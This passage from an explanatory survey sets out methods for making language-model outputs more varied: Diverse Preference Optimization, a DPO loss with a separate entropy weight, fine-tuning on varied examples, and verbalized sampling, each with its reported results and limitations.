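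With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SPS reached a pass@128 of 63.3 per cent on the BRUMO mathematics competition, ten points more than GRPO. A program checked the final answers. Pass@128 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 128 attempts, so the gain is not direct evidence that the model solves any one problem in more ways.

### Choosing a rare winner and a common loser

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change which pairs it trains on. They sample many responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They use the rarest response in the high-scoring group as the chosen one and the most common response in the low-scoring group as the rejected one. A setting ρ determines how far the two groups extend from the best and worst scores. At ρ = 0, the method picks the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as in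 ordinary DPO.

In their first task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs per model and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs, meaning those in the required format. "Online" means that the training pairs came from the model as it changed during training.

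| Model | Distinct values, average of the three attributes | Valid outputs | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| Online Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The paper's main reported gain, 45.6 per cent, is the difference in percentage points between 54.1 and 8.5. Variety grew more than sixfold, while the quality scores held steady.

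The comparison with the untrained model is less fair, because the share of distinct values tends to fall as the number of valid outputs grows. Per 10,000 requests, valid outputs contained about 1,100 distinct values per attribute for the untrained model and about 2,000 for ordinary DPO, so by that count DPO did not reduce variety.

In this task, all valid outputs received the same reward, so the rejected response was usually valid too. The method increased the spread by deliberately lowering the probability of common valid answers. This is reasonable if one first name appears in more than a tenth of outputs, as "Astrid" did before training. But the validity check tests only the format, so an invented city would count as both valid and new.

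The second task asked for five words that could be used in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 per cent, the new method produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, while the reward-model score fell by 6.4 per cent. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". Lists from the new method contained 58 different words and had the same average score. A list of keywords is close to a list of ideas, so the extra words probably reflect some variety in content.

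The effect was smaller in full stories. The researchers gave each model's keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from them. Stories from the new method's keywords used 814 distinct words per title, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the original model's keywords. Their quality score was 0.160, compared with 0.164 for DPO. The measures for this task count words and repeated text, so they don't measure whether the plots differed more.

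### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a penalty for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely. In ordinary training, β controls both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy part its own strength, α. The DPO loss then becomes

loss = −log σ( α × log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β × log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] )

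When α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. A larger α flattens the optimal distribution by raising every probability to the power β/α and rescaling. If α is twice β, a 100:1 ratio between two outputs shrinks to 10:1. With the same doubling at β = 0.1, the optimal ratio after a 3–2 vote between equally likely outputs falls from 58:1 to about 8:1. A pair with a single hard label still has no finite optimum.

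Unlike MARA, this method does not distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The next table shows the results of applying it to the same common and rare correct answers, with β = 0.1.

| Optimum | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
| α = 0.2, one wrong answer | 0.905 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| α = 0.2, a thousand equally likely wrong answers | 0.786 | 0.079 | 0.136 |

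Flattening costs little if there are few wrong answers, but much more if there are many, as there are for most prompts.

Raising the sampling temperature has a similar drawback and often does worse, because it flattens the distribution for each token separately, and one bad token can spoil the rest of a text. The new loss flattens the distribution over whole texts, so at the optimum the best text remains the most likely.

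To compare the two, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured quality by comparisons with GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, by a separate reward model, and by how likely the text was under the reference model. Their three measures of variety, which concern meaning more than wording, were the distance in meaning between responses and a judge model's ratings of how far responses disagreed and how much their content differed.

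For all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, the new loss gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of them, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens. In the other three, DPO with those rules did as well or better, and the rules require no retraining. Quality eventually fell as variety rose.

The researchers also trained another version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on school and competition mathematics. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, the model trained with the new loss solved 10 per cent more than the DPO model within 128 attempts, and it matched that model's result after 84 attempts. Its first attempts were worse, so the benefit depends on being able to recognise a correct solution among many.

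Some concentration of probability may also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the conversation dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority removes noise that matching the vote shares exactly would preserve. They got the best results with α between β and 1, the value that would match the votes.

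### Fine-tuning on varied examples

Supervised fine-tuning does not rank outputs, and with enough examples the best fit is the distribution the examples came from. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested whether models' outputs are as varied as that distribution in practice.

Researchers measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. If people choose between two options 60 to 40, this chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that chooses 90 to 10, it is 0.82, so the ratio of the model's figure to the human one is 1.58. The model has too little variety if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

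They fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the median for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the median further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's median rose to 2.22 before falling back towards 1.

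A second trial used human-written solutions to coding problems. Skobelev and colleagues removed comments and differences in names before comparing the programs' structure, so rewording did not count as variety. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models showed more variety than the human solutions and the two Gemma models showed less, with median ratios of model to human variety from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios closer to 1.

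They also prove that the model's and the target's chances of agreement differ by at most the square root of KL(target, model). A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the difference to 0.1. For long texts, the divergence may easily exceed 1, and then the bound is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

A model's answers can be as varied as people's but be wrong or occur in different proportions. A model that chooses 40 to 60 when people choose 60 to 40 has a ratio of exactly 1. In the programming trial, the human programs had all passed the tests, but the measurement included any valid Python the model wrote, whether or not it solved the problem.

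To use fine-tuning as a remedy, developers need enough examples from a source as varied as they want the model to be. The model-written examples for Olmo 3 may not have been varied enough. Later preference training could still narrow the range of the model's outputs.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling requires no training. The user asks for several answers in one response, for example five jokes with a probability for each, and then picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly in tests on poems, stories and jokes, and that it did not reduce factual accuracy or safety in other tests.

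Suppose training has left acceptable answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.88, 0.06 and 0.03. A user who asks for one answer will usually get A, but a user who asks for three different answers may get all three, and choosing among them at random then gives each a one-third chance. The method works because the model can still produce the less likely answers when a request requires them, as GPT-4o did in the survey test by Jang and colleagues.

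The method does not change the trained distribution, so anyone who asks in the ordinary way still gets A. Longer lists take more time and computing power, which matters more for essays than for jokes. Answers in one list are also not independent. The model may make them differ from each other but write nearly the same list for the next user, so variety within a list can overstate variety between users. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may match neither its actual probabilities nor how often people would give each answer.
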